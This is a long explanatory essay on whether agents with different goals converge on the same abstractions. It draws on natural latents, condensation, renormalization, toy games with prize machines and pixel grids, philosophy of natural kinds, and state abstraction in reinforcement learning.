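When all their conditions hold, the theorems establish that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's mediator contains the information needed to reconstruct it. This doesn't mean agents will use natural latents, because Bob might hold much more information, or store what is needed in a form that is hard to use. Wentworth pointed out on AXRP that an optimal system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out. He expects the pressure towards recognisable concepts to come from somewhere else, such as a need for strategies that still work when the data change a little.

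Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for why optimised systems might converge. A system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel would benefit from sending only the smallest mediator. A system that must still work after losing any single input would benefit from tracking information that the other inputs also reveal. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a theorem about learning, and both assume that the system benefits from predicting these particular observables.

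### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* begins with a set of questions an agent might have to answer. *Condensation*, Abram Demski's 2025 review of the theory, explains it using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A guest may ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerks fetch, however much they store.

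Suppose guests ask about the left column of lamps, the right column, or both. With one notebook per column, a clerk must fetch four bits to answer a question about both, because S is in both notebooks. The two columns together contain only three bits. It is better to put S in a notebook tagged with both questions, and A and B in separate notebooks. The clerks then fetch two bits for one column and three for both, which is the minimum in each case. Eisenstat calls an arrangement *perfect* when it reaches the minimum for every combination of questions.

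He proved that any two nearly perfect arrangements for the same questions must approximately correspond. *A summary of condensation* (2026) includes a proof that the agreement between natural latents is a special case. Condensation is more general because it can organise several concepts into a hierarchy. In one of the paper's examples, points fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has a variable for each cluster's location and another for each group. It works well because even a single point gives a fairly good estimate of its cluster's location.

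Natural latents leave out A and B, which concern only one observable each, while condensation gives each of them a notebook. An agent who wants to guess A can therefore find A as a separate concept. But this is possible only because the desk has unlimited storage and discards nothing. If it had room for only one notebook, the theory wouldn't determine which one to keep. Condensation identifies good places to divide information, which helps a bounded agent, but the agent still has to decide which pieces to drop.

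The questions come from outside the theory. Demski's review interprets them as "questions of interest to us". According to *Condensation and relevance* (2026), condensation and natural latents both assume that agents already share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and then derive further agreement. Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and prefers to talk about commonalities between agents. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation still yields one correct set of latents, apart from relabelling, when the conditions hold.

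*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example of how the choice of variables affects the result. A coin toss selects a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two possibilities from that topic. The best arrangement files the topic under all three words and the remaining bit about each word under that word alone. If the topic is filed under only the last two words, answering questions about the first two requires fetching the topic twice.

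The same post applied the method to features from small language models, treating positions in a passage as the variables. It found shared structure in the openings of children's stories, where "once upon a time" nearly always occupies the same positions. It found almost none in random windows of web text, where a given position has no consistent role. Web text does contain topics and grammar, and dividing it into phrases instead of positions might have revealed them. These results are suggestive at best, and they don't test the theorem about agreement, since the post never checked whether two good representations contain the same concepts.

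Demski mentions other limitations. Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and the theory ignores computing time. The rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag looks artificial. If clerks could choose which notebooks to fetch, they would do best to write a separate answer for every combination of questions and would have no reason to keep shared concepts.

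### The position of one molecule

Someone might reply that pressure is a good concept only because people care about large-scale things. An agent who cares about the location of one molecule would need a different partition of the gas's possible states, because the pressure gives practically no information about where that molecule is, just as S gives no information about A.

Wentworth answers this objection by considering an agent that measures the gas now and wants to predict the molecule's position later. The later position is part of the later state of the gas, and pressure, volume and temperature contain almost everything that a realistic measurement now can reveal about that state. They are therefore still the right summary. They don't predict the position well, but nothing else the agent could measure does any better. If the agent cares only about, say, the tenth binary digit of the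 position, it can't improve on guessing, and it has no use for any abstraction of the gas.

This relies on chaos. Suppose an error in a molecule's position grows tenfold with each collision. Predicting the position 30 collisions ahead then requires 30 more decimal digits of precision at the start. A molecule of air at room temperature collides several billion times a second, so 30 collisions take a few nanoseconds. The temperature and volume, by contrast, can stay the same for hours in an insulated, sealed container. More generally, Wentworth and Lorell write that if one part of a system's state stays fixed while the rest is randomly scrambled, the fixed part should be an approximate natural latent between earlier and later states.

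One sceptic objected that this didn't answer the original question of which partition the agent should track. Wentworth replied that an agent's sensors determine which distinctions are available to it, and the agent can only choose what further information to discard. The sceptic accepted this but concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer, since a creature with different sensors might have different summaries. The sceptic added that they might also depend on goals, if an abstraction is defined as a summary for one chosen variable rather than for everything the sensors can track. Wentworth agreed with that description.

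The sceptic conceded a good deal too. An agent can't use a distinction it can't detect, so evolution is unlikely to produce creatures whose goals depend on one. Agents can also extend their senses. People can't see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras, and agents who keep building instruments may end up able to track much the same things as each other. The sceptic found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it. The next section, on instrumental reasons for agreement, covers Wentworth's further argument that agents who learn their exact goals late have reason to acquire many abstractions.

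Wentworth's answer is convincing about prediction, but it doesn't apply if the prize is for the molecule's position *now* and the agent has an instrument that can measure it. That agent should record the position and ignore the pressure. Chaos and the lack of such an instrument make this case unusual in most real gases, but those are facts about physics and equipment. By contrast, the position of a molecule fixed in a crystal stays predictable for years.

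### Why physicists keep the magnetisation

Physicists used the *renormalization group* to decide which details matter at large scales long before anyone proposed natural latents. In this method, they repeatedly replace a detailed description of a material with a coarser one and work out which quantities become more important and which fade away. They call the quantities that continue to matter *relevant*. Each quantity has a *scaling dimension*, and the lower this number, the more slowly its influence fades with distance.

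Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, compared this with the information bottleneck, which compresses one variable while keeping information about another. They compressed a block of material to predict everything beyond a buffer zone next to it. They proved that with a large enough buffer, the best heavily compressed description depends on the block only through the quantity physicists call most relevant.

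They checked the result numerically on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, at the temperature below which it becomes magnetised. The grid formed a cylinder three magnets around, and they described a block with a single up-or-down value. When information about distant magnets had a low weight, the best description did not depend on the block. Above a certain weight, it began to track the magnetisation at the block's edge. This threshold closely matched their prediction.

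Their formula also shows how distance affects which quantities are worth tracking. On a wide cylinder with circumference L and a buffer of length L_B, the signal strength of the most relevant quantity is proportional to e^(−4πΔ·L_B/L), where Δ is its scaling dimension. In the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the magnetisation and 1 for the energy. If the same factor applies to both, a buffer as long as the circumference reduces the magnetisation's signal to about a fifth and the energy's to about 3.5 millionths. A distant observer with little capacity should therefore track the magnetisation, and doubling the buffer makes the energy even less worth tracking.

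This is good evidence that information at a distance selects the quantities that physicists already considered important for other reasons. But it applies to a particular class of physical systems, and the choice of what to predict still matters. Gordon and colleagues write that relevant features of any data "are only meaningfully defined relative to the task at hand". They chose to predict the distant environment because they wanted to recover large-scale physics, and the width of the buffer determines which short-range patterns can be discarded. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) notes that most versions of the renormalization group instead require an ordering of the system's components in advance. With either method, physicists have to specify something before they discard details.

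### Is prediction a goal?

Prediction is a goal in one of the senses from the first section, because it supplies a score. It doesn't require an aim that the agent holds in mind, or a history of selection. It also requires the agent to specify unusually little compared with other scores. In the lamp example, once you know S, the rest of the left column doesn't change the odds of anything in the right column. It therefore can't change the expected payoff of any action either, as long as the payoff depends only on the action and the right column. Two generals who fear different errors about the right column can therefore both use S. If the whole natural latent fits in an agent's memory, the agent has to specify what it wants to predict before compressing, but not how bad each error is.

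We still have to choose which variables to predict. If the lamps keep their states overnight, the left column will be the same tomorrow as it is today, so the natural latent between the two days includes A as well as S. A dropped out earlier only because the right column contained no information about it. The scout example in the first section left open whether bombers influence more distant variables than bluejays do. We can use the theory to make that question more precise by measuring what each reveals about a chosen region, but an ornithologist and a strategist might choose different regions.

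Which concepts help an agent predict also depends on how far ahead it looks. The exact positions and velocities of nearby molecules may predict where one of them will be over the next few nanoseconds, and someone studying individual collisions would need them. Pressure and temperature are the better summary for anyone looking a second ahead. Similarly, a harbour pilot bringing in a ship over the next minute may care about a wave that will be gone before another ship arrives.

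Accuracy becomes a problem when the natural latent is too big for the agent's memory. The previous section considered three ways to sort the number of heads in 1,000 flips into eight groups. Suppose Carol, who doesn't know the coin's bias, wants to predict her second batch. The remainder after dividing the first count by eight is almost useless to her, because the second batch's remainder will nearly always be unrelated. Prediction therefore rules out grouping by remainder, even though the remainder keeps about as many bits about the first batch as eight equal ranges do. If we extend the paper's figure of 0.058 bits to seven boundaries, eight equal ranges give about 2.65 bits about the number of heads in the second batch. Six narrow ranges covering the counts from 450 to 550, with two wide ones covering everything else, give at most 1.6 bits.

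An agent who values every bit of information about the next batch equally should therefore use the equal ranges. The casino inspector also wants to predict how the coin will behave, but should use the narrow ranges to look for small departures from fairness.

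## When do agents with different goals prefer the same abstraction?

The casino inspector and the agent who values every bit equally group the same coin's results differently only because their goals differ. The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* uses a similar case to object to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

Its example is a game on a grid of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white. A player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps the player gets a score, and the next game starts from a random pattern. Player A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, Player A could store separate instructions for all 36 pixels. But if its training penalises long programs, it will probably learn to make the top half black and the bottom half white, which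 treats all 18 pixels in each half the same.

Player B has the same senses and the same penalty on long programs, but scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4 × 4 square. According to the post, B should learn "rim" and "centre" and never form the concept "top half".

Nobody seems to have trained these players, but counting squares supports the prediction. Each half of the grid contains 10 rim squares and 8 central ones, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help a player tell whether it is on the rim. If A could tell only rim from centre, it would get 18 of its 36 points, the average for a random grid. If B could tell only top from bottom, its best option would be to paint everything white, which would get it 20.

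The post concludes that when agents share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the agents are similar. They need similar senses, environments, constraints and utility functions. With that many conditions, the natural abstraction hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical agents form identical abstractions.

Alex Altair suggested a less drastic reading in a conversation described in the post. Small changes to a utility function might change the abstractions only slightly, so that only very different goals would lead to very different abstractions. The grid fits this quite well. A player who disagrees with A about the colour of one square can use A's two halves and still get 35 points, whereas A and B disagree about 18 squares.

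### Cheap and correct

Wentworth replied in the comments that agents need mostly the same environment, but not similar goals, to converge on the same abstractions. He said that a failure to converge under different goals would be one of the clearest ways to falsify his hypothesis. But he expects convergence only if the goals reward fairly general capabilities and the agents acquire them.

In his view, any environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. A very capable, general agent needs nearly all of them, though it may pick some up only when it needs them. A narrower agent uses a subset, so two narrow agents could have few abstractions in common. He doesn't expect agents to use a continuum of different abstractions.

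An agent could do without this set by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, which would be correct but take an enormous amount of computation. It could also use concepts that don't match the world, which might take little computation but would lead to bad predictions. Wentworth claims that reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both correct and computationally efficient.

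The pixel game is weak evidence against this claim because it doesn't require general capabilities and its starting pattern is random. No pixel carries information about any other, so the board lacks the redundancy that natural latents depend on. There are about 34 billion ways to divide the 36 squares into two groups, and nothing on the board favours one over another, so it isn't surprising that the best division depends entirely on the score.

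But Wentworth's version is also hard to test. If narrow agents can use any subset, two agents with different abstractions don't count against it. Evidence against it would have to be very capable agents that disagree, or an abstraction outside the set, and nobody has a list of what is in the set. The post's author similarly complained in the comments that people readily agree that many systems don't converge but don't treat this as evidence against the hypothesis.

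According to Wentworth, a general agent would learn so many abstractions because it may find out only late exactly what it should do. He compares this to a board game in which the players learn the winning condition near the end. Until then it makes sense to collect resources, gather information and build tools, because these will probably help whatever the condition is. In the pixel game, a player who will learn only at the end whether A's or B's scoring applies should divide the grid into four regions: top rim, top centre, bottom rim and bottom centre. Two such players would share an abstraction even if they later received different scoring rules.

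One critic replied that agents may share *potential* subgoals without sharing actual ones. A bounded agent learns only the tiny share of potentially useful abstractions that help with what it is actually doing. Its final goals may also require concepts that nobody else needs. For example, the critic doubted that anyone but a religious Jew would naturally develop the concept of a kosher animal.

### Playing on the same board

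Another commenter suggested putting A and B on the same grid. A then has a reason to learn "rim" and "centre", because B's moves affect A's score and A can't predict them without those concepts. The two players want the same colour on 18 squares and opposite colours on the other 18. If A makes a top corner black early, B will turn it white again, so A should leave the contested squares until the last moment. To know which squares are contested, A has to combine its own distinction with B's.

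The commenter seems right that this is a clean counterexample to the claim that agents need similar utility functions to share abstractions. But A learns about the rim only because B's goal is now a fact about A's world, so the example doesn't show that "rim" would be natural if nobody had wanted a white rim.

Outside games, too, an abstraction can spread from agents whose goals require it to agents who only need to predict them. Honeybees dance to tell each other where to find flowers, and according to the post, people understand these dances only because some people wanted to and spent years studying them. A butcher who follows no religious rules may still need to know which animals are kosher because some of his customers care.

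### A world with shared outcomes

*Natural Abstraction*, which earlier sections used for its results about partitions, asks what kind of world would make agents agree without having to model each other. Its model has five steps:

1. The world is in some state x.
2. The agent turns x into a message m.
3. The agent chooses an action a, knowing only m.
4. The state and the action together lead to an outcome w, according to a rule T(x,a) that may involve chance.
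5. The agent receives a utility U(w), which depends only on the outcome.

The abstraction is how the agent assigns states to messages, because it has to treat states with the same message alike. The agent's capacity is the number of available messages. We can then ask which assignment is best under each utility function, if every agent acts as well as it can given its messages.

Step 4 distinguishes this model from the earlier one, in which a prize for naming the right group could make any partition the best of its size. Here, an agent can care about naming the group only if the outcomes record it. When many combinations of state and action lead to the same outcome, agents can want different outcomes and still need the same information. For example, drivers going to different towns across a river all need to know whether the bridge is open.

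We can picture the post's main example as a machine with ten prizes. The machine displays one of four colours and one of five numbers, and all 20 combinations are equally likely. A helper sees the display and sends a message to the player, who selects a prize and presses either a colour button or a number button. The machine releases the selected prize 99% of the time if the player presses the matching colour, and every time if the player presses the matching number. If the button doesn't match, the machine releases nothing.

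With four messages, the helper can name the colour, and the player wins 99% of the time. If the helper names the number instead, four messages cover only four of the five numbers, so the player wins 80% of the time. With a fifth message, the helper can name every number and the player always wins. A helper who stuck with colours could use the fifth message to pick out one of the numbers, but the player would win only slightly more often.

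| Messages available | Best chance of winning if the helper names colours | Best chance if the helper names numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.992 | 1.00 |

The best abstraction doesn't depend on which prize the player wants. A player with four messages should use colours and a player with five should use numbers, whether they want the first prize or the tenth. A player who would rather win nothing can do that under either plan. Colour and number are independent, so the two abstractions have zero mutual information. Two players who want the same prize should therefore use unrelated abstractions if one has four messages and the other has five.

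The parcel lockers produced a similar switch for a single goal, but here it happens for every goal at once. The player must still prefer some outcomes to others, since a player who didn't care about winning would have no reason to prefer any message. The buttons and the number of messages determine the abstraction, whichever prize the player prefers. The post adds that one can extend the example to a chain of any length, with a new and unrelated abstraction at each capacity.

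### When agreement breaks down

In the post's second example, agents with different goals prefer the same abstraction at first, but then stop agreeing. Suppose the machine displays one of four colours and one of *ten* numbers, one for each prize, so there are 40 combinations. The colour buttons work as before. Each combination also has a special button that always releases the prize with that number, but only when the machine displays that combination.

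With four messages, everyone should still name the colour, which wins 99% of the time. With five, the best abstraction depends on which prize a player wants. Someone who wants prize 7 should use the extra message for a case such as "red 7", and someone who wants prize 3 for a case such as "red 3".

The post says that this disagreement lasts from 5 to 13 messages and that everyone agrees again at 14. The disagreement in that range follows from the rule for the special buttons, but the return to agreement at 14 does not seem to. Each of the 40 combinations has its own special button, and merging any two would hurt at least one player. Under that rule, agreement should return only at 40 messages.

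The players have little to gain from the distinctions they disagree about. The fifth message raises a player's chance of winning from 0.99 to 0.99025, and eight messages bring it to 0.991, the highest possible. The post notes that the best abstractions larger than size four all keep the colours apart and add further distinctions. If each additional message carried even a small penalty, everyone would stop at the four colours.

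Here, agents share a small set of important distinctions, and their goals affect only less valuable details. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs this pattern to be useful. However, the post acknowledges that the abstractions converge because the environment was deliberately built to force them to. The model can't show whether real environments are more like the four colours or the random pixels, which is an empirical question.

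### From all goals to most goals

One strange goal is enough to prevent universal agreement, so the post also considers which abstraction is better for most goals. Suppose a sailor who knows the tide can reach any of three harbours, while a sailor who knows only the wind can reach only a fourth harbour. If a sailor's favourite harbour is equally likely to be any of the four, knowing the tide is better three times out of four.

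The post proves a general version of this. Suppose the outcomes available under one abstraction contain *k* copies of those available under another, where a copy is the same set with some outcomes swapped for others. Then it is at least *k* times as likely that only the first abstraction is optimal as that only the second is. This assumes that swapping outcomes doesn't change the probabilities of different goals, so no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite.

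*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with different final goals tend to want the same means, such as money, because they are useful for many goals. The post borrows its method from Alex Turner's theorems about power-seeking, in which an agent has more power in situations where it could achieve more on average across many possible goals. It treats choosing an abstraction as the agent's first move and choosing how to act on the messages as its second. An agent that picks the abstraction that lets it reach more outcomes is then seeking power in Turner's sense, so the post concludes that a weak form of natural abstraction is a special case of power-seeking.

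A comment on *Abstractions are not Natural* made the same connection informally. A few levers in the environment control much of what happens in the long term. Agents with long-term goals all want to control these levers, so they need to know where the levers are and what position they are in.

The assumption about the probabilities of goals is doubtful, though. Evolution and training don't produce goals at random, and people are far more likely to want food than to want a particular grain of sand moved one metre. Agreement could therefore be either more or less common than the theorem implies. For example, if everybody wanted to reach the fourth harbour, they would all learn about the wind.

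A majority vote among goals also might not produce a winner. Suppose three agents rank the abstractions P, Q and R from best to worst as PQR, QRP and RPQ. Two of the three then prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P. *Natural Abstraction* reports that such cycles can occur even when the probability distribution over goals is symmetric across outcomes. It avoids them by comparing abstractions by their average utility, or by how often each is the best one available.

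The post proves that some abstractions are generally preferable to others, which it calls obvious. This result is much weaker than the hypothesis that motivated it. The practical uses people have in mind would require most agents to converge on a small number of abstractions, and the post doesn't prove that they do.

The model also treats states and outcomes as lists of unrelated items, with no parts, distances or passage of time, so it can't express Wentworth's idea that abstractions carry information about things far away. It is mostly used to check whether two abstractions are exactly the same, although near agreement might be enough in practice. It leaves out the computation needed to form and use an abstraction, and it assumes that agents always choose the best policy.

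Counting messages may also exaggerate how much capacity matters. Wentworth points out that people can reason about the DNA that trees of one kind share without knowing the sequence. A small agent might be able to refer to a concept far too large for it to store, and could then share that concept with a larger agent. The post describes this as plausible but says someone would have to model how it works.

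### Shared pressures

Even when agents agree on an abstraction, the reason may lie as much in the agents as in the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from May 2026, compares abstractions to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which have a similar shape despite very different ancestors because both animals have to swim fast without wasting energy. The shape also depends on having a spine, since squid hunt in the same water without one and look completely different.

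On this view, agents converge on an abstraction when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and they may stop agreeing if either changes. According to the post, aliens anywhere in our universe should discover arithmetic and geometry. If they were about our size and lived in similar surroundings, they would probably also have concepts like "liquid", "container" and "obstacle". They would probably share concepts like "chair" and "promise" only if they studied the Earth or learned from human data.

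One commenter replied that the important pressures are nearly universal, because practically every agent needs to predict well while using little time and memory. The commenter thought that if agents had to share more than this to agree, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. The prize machine shows that the amount of memory can matter too. Every player is under pressure to use few messages, but players with room for four messages and players with room for five end up with unrelated abstractions.

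The commenter's two universal pressures could explain why agents share concepts of large, stable regularities, but probably not why they would share every concept that one of them finds useful, because pressure to compress doesn't determine which distinctions to drop.

### Natural kinds as bottlenecks

Philosophers have a similar debate about *natural kinds*, the categories that seem to reflect real divisions in nature. Bosons are a standard example, while animals born on a Tuesday are not a natural kind. Realists think these divisions exist independently of us. Pragmatists such as Philip Kitcher think categories are good when they serve our purposes, which we set ourselves.

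Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, proposes a position in between. Natural kinds are the categories that serve us well and would also serve a wide range of other agents, with different aims and different cognitive capacities. She compares these aims to liquid flowing to the neck of a bottle. (Her idea is unrelated to the information bottleneck.)

Not every universe would have such categories, but Franklin-Hall thinks ours does, partly because many features occur together in the same individuals, and because those individuals play many roles in the systems they belong to. A chemist, a jeweller and an electrician, for instance, can all use the category "gold", since the same atoms resist corrosion, shine and conduct electricity. Animals born on a Tuesday have little in common besides the day of their birth, so very few projects would benefit from grouping them.

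She still counts her view as anti-realist, because the relevant range of agents depends on what humans are like. If humans had been very different, a different range would have been relevant, and the natural kinds might have been different too. But one person's change of plans wouldn't affect the kinds, so they are fairly objective, though not completely independent of minds. Realists will object that a category serves many agents *because* it is natural, not the other way around. That objection may not matter much for predicting which abstractions agents will share, since both sides could expect the same ones.

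Franklin-Hall's range includes agents with different capacities, so it matters in practice whether a natural kind has to be the *best* category for all of them or only serve them well. In the prize machine, neither colour nor number is best both for players with four messages and for players with five, so the machine has no natural kinds by the first standard. By the second, colour qualifies, because it gives players with four messages a 99% chance of winning and players with five 99.2%. Number doesn't qualify, because players with four messages would win only 80% of the time. Agents who accept slightly less than the best can therefore agree on a category even when no category is best for all of them.

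### Can an abstraction reveal a goal?

If many different goals lead to the same abstraction, an observer can't learn much about an agent's goal from seeing it use that abstraction. This affects the more modest claim that a defender of *No Abstraction Without a Goal* eventually made, which was that "tree" helps with only some possible goals, so an agent's use of it is evidence about what the agent wants.

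The more goals an abstraction is useful for, the less we learn about an agent's goal from seeing the agent use it. Suppose an agent has one of 100 equally likely goals and uses an abstraction exactly when it is useful for that goal. If the abstraction is useful for 60 of the goals, seeing the agent use it leaves 60 possibilities, which provides log₂(100/60) = 0.74 bits of information about the goal. If it is useful for only two, seeing the agent use it provides log₂(100/2) = 5.64 bits. A perfectly natural abstraction would be useful for all 100 goals, so its use would provide no information about which one the agent has.

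An observer can learn more about an agent's goal when the agent doesn't use a common abstraction than when it does. If the agent lacks the abstraction that helps with 60 of the 100 possible goals, 40 remain, and the observer gains 1.32 bits of information. An observer who can check for only one abstraction should check for the common one, because this provides 0.97 bits on average, compared with 0.14 for the rare one. The agent almost certainly doesn't use the rare one, so the observer would probably learn very little by checking for it.

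These figures assume that agents never use an abstraction they don't need, which is unrealistic because people pick up concepts from their language, schooling and senses. Suppose an agent whose goal doesn't require an abstraction still has a 5% chance of using it. Seeing an agent use the rare abstraction then provides only 0.79 bits about its goal instead of 5.64, because only 29% of the agents who use it have one of the two goals that require it. The common abstraction provides 0.55 bits, so the rare one is now only slightly more informative.

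An observer who saw a player using colours on the first prize machine would learn nothing about which of the ten prizes the player wanted. But if the observer knew that the player had either four or five messages and used them as well as possible, the observer could infer from the use of colours that the player had four. On the second machine, if a player with five messages set aside "red 7", the observer could infer that the player wanted prize 7. If all ten prizes were equally likely beforehand, the observer would gain log₂10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information.

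## How detailed must a world model be for one goal, and for many?

Each player at the prize machine made a single choice, but most agents act many times. Each action changes the situation they face next, so they also have to predict what their actions will do. A *world model* is the internal description an agent uses to make these predictions. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people still use the term for very different things, from video generators to learned simulators. A world model can describe different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what helps with prediction and decisions. The most helpful levels depend on how many different goals the agent may have to serve.

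### A robot, a lamp and a screen

Reinforcement learning describes a world by its *states*, the *actions* available in them, the *transition probabilities* P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the *reward* r(s,a) for taking that action in that state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 that arrives *t* steps from now is worth γ^t now.

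Suppose a robot is in a corridor with four positions, numbered 1 to 4. A lamp is red or green, and a screen on the wall shows one of three pictures. That gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 states, or 4.58 bits. At each step, the robot can move left, move right, press a button that changes the lamp's colour, or wait. The picture changes at random whatever the robot does. The robot's next position depends only on its current position and its action, and the lamp's next colour only on its current colour and the robot's action.

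A charger at position 3 gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step it spends there, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying at the charger forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Positions 2 and 4 are one step away, so each is worth 9, and position 1 is two steps away, so it is worth 8.1. The lamp and the screen don't affect these values.

How many groups of states does the robot need? Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, ordered partitions by how much they preserve. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, the kind of world just described.) Their ordering has five levels, of which three matter most here:

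- *The full model.* Two states can share a group only if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group.
- *Action values.* Two states can share a group only if every action is worth the same in both, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.
- *The best action.* Two states can share a group if the same action is best in both.

A partition that preserves the full model also preserves action values, and one that preserves action values also preserves the best action. The reverse isn't true. In one state, every action might give a reward of 0.9 immediately, and in another, every action might give a reward of 1 a step later. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, these rewards are worth the same, so a partition that preserves only action values can merge the two states, although their rewards differ in size and timing.

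For the robot, the full model and the action values both require four groups, one for each position. Positions 2 and 4 are equally valuable, but moving right is worth 9 at position 2 and only 8.1 at position 4, where the robot bumps into the wall. Choosing the best action requires only three groups, because the robot should move right from both 1 and 2, wait at 3, and move left from 4.

However, Li, Walsh and Littman found that an agent learning with best-action groups may never find the best policy, even though those groups are enough to express it. The agent averages its experiences at positions 1 and 2 together, although they have different values.

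### A model can be wrong and still be good enough

The robot might instead have a detailed simulation of the corridor that is wrong in places. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it for models that help with planning. Their definition relies on the *Bellman update*, the basic step in many planning methods. Let v(s) be a guess at the value of each state, and let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy π chooses a in s. The update looks one step ahead:

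(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)·[r(s,a) + γ·Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)·v(s′)].

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose every v in the set depends only on the robot's position. Then a model in which the screen always shows a cat is value equivalent to the true model, and so is one in which the lamp never changes. The true model has 24 × 24 = 576 transition probabilities for each action, but these updates depend only on the 4 × 4 = 16 probabilities of moving between positions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that classical methods of learning a model ignore how the agent will use it, so they may model irrelevant aspects of the environment. In this corridor, such a method might learn a great deal about the screen. Grimm and colleagues think value equivalence helps explain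 the success of several systems that plan with learned models, including the game-playing program MuZero.

A model can be wrong in fewer ways as the sets of policies and functions grow. Suppose a policy always chooses action a. The update is r(s,a) + γ·P(s′|s,a) for a function that is 1 in one state s′ and 0 everywhere else, and r(s,a) for a function that is 0 everywhere. Subtracting the second update from the first and dividing by γ gives the exact transition probability. If the sets include such a function for every state and such a policy for every action, only the true model is value equivalent to the environment.

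### When the reward changes

Suppose someone moves the charger from position 3 to position 2. The robot now has to move right from position 1 and stop at position 2. A robot that kept only the best-action groups for the charger's old position can't do this, because it can't tell positions 1 and 2 apart. A robot with four groups only has to learn where the charger is now.

*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) compares abstractions that let an agent predict its future rewards with abstractions that only let it earn as much reward as possible on the current task. In simulations, the reward-predictive abstractions transferred to tasks with different rewards and transitions, because they record which states are equivalent rather than what to do in them. Two abstractions can therefore work equally well for the current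 task even if one is much more useful for later tasks.

But the new task has to treat the same states as equivalent. Suppose the robot now gets a reward of 1 for every step in which the lamp is green, and nothing for charging. Its four position groups predicted the old rewards perfectly, but they contain no information about the lamp, so the robot can't tell whether to press the button. For the new reward it needs only two groups, red and green, and can ignore its position. If it has to be ready for either reward, it needs 4 × 2 = 8 groups, or 3 bits, and can still ignore the screen.

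The general rule uses the *common refinement* of several partitions, in which two states share a group only if they share a group in every one of the original partitions. If each goal needs all the distinctions in its own partition, an agent that serves all the goals without loss needs at least the common refinement. Any coarser description would merge two states that one of the goals needs to keep apart. For two partitions, the number of bits it takes is

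H(P₁) + H(P₂) − I(P₁;P₂).

Position and colour are independent, so the robot needs 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 bits. If the second reward depended only on whether the robot was in the left half of the corridor, the total would be 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits, and the second goal would require no extra bits.

So the variety of the goals matters more than their number. A thousand rewards that depend only on position never require more than four groups. But five rewards that each need a single yes-or-no distinction can require all 24 states, because five such distinctions can separate up to 32.

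The common refinement also covers only the goals on the list. Suppose someone flips two coins every second, and a hidden switch determines whether they land alike or differently. Each coin is equally likely to land heads or tails in either case, so an agent that predicts only one coin can ignore the switch. An agent that predicts whether both will land heads needs to track it, because the chance is one half when the coins land alike and zero when they land differently. A goal that combines two others can therefore require a distinction that neither of them needs.

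### How much detail is worth having?

An agent that accepts slightly less than the best result can do with fewer distinctions, as the rate-distortion function R(D) shows for a single message. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, applies the same idea to agents that act repeatedly. The penalty for treating one state and action like another is the difference between their rewards plus γ times the distance between the states they lead to. The best abstraction minimises

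I(S̄;S) + λ·I(Ā;S,A|S̄) + β·(average penalty),

where S̄ and Ā are the simplified states and actions. The first two terms count the bits that the agent keeps about states and actions. As in the information bottleneck, a larger β produces a more detailed abstraction.

Rosas also proposes a rule for adding detail during learning. He proves that the error in the agent's estimate of value is at most

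(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving its simplified problem, and the abstraction error bounds the harm from simplifying it. If both are 0.05 and γ is 0.9, the agent's estimate can be off by as much as 1. Once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error, more practice on the simplified problem helps little, so the agent should switch to a finer description.

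He tested the rule on three standard problems. In Four Rooms, the agent finds its way through doorways. In Taxi, it picks up and drops off a passenger, and in DoorKey it must fetch a key before it can open a door. The table shows the effective share of all state-action pairs that the agent still distinguished when it first performed optimally. The baseline is the exact method, which merges only pairs that are perfectly equivalent for planning.

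| Task | Exact method | Rosas's rule | States kept | Actions kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Rooms | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

The agent could drop more than the exact method allows because it only had to act optimally, not know the exact value of every action. Most of the savings came from merging places in Four Rooms and from merging actions in Taxi, because picking up and dropping off matter only in a few situations. Taxi also allowed the least simplification at the start, and the coarsest abstractions performed poorly.

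In another test, the agent had to keep a ring of computers running by rebooting one at a time. Each computer was more likely to fail when its neighbours were down. As the ring grew from two computers to seven, the agent needed a smaller share of the available information to get 99% of the best possible result. Its simplified states mostly reflected the number of failed computers and the local pattern of failures.

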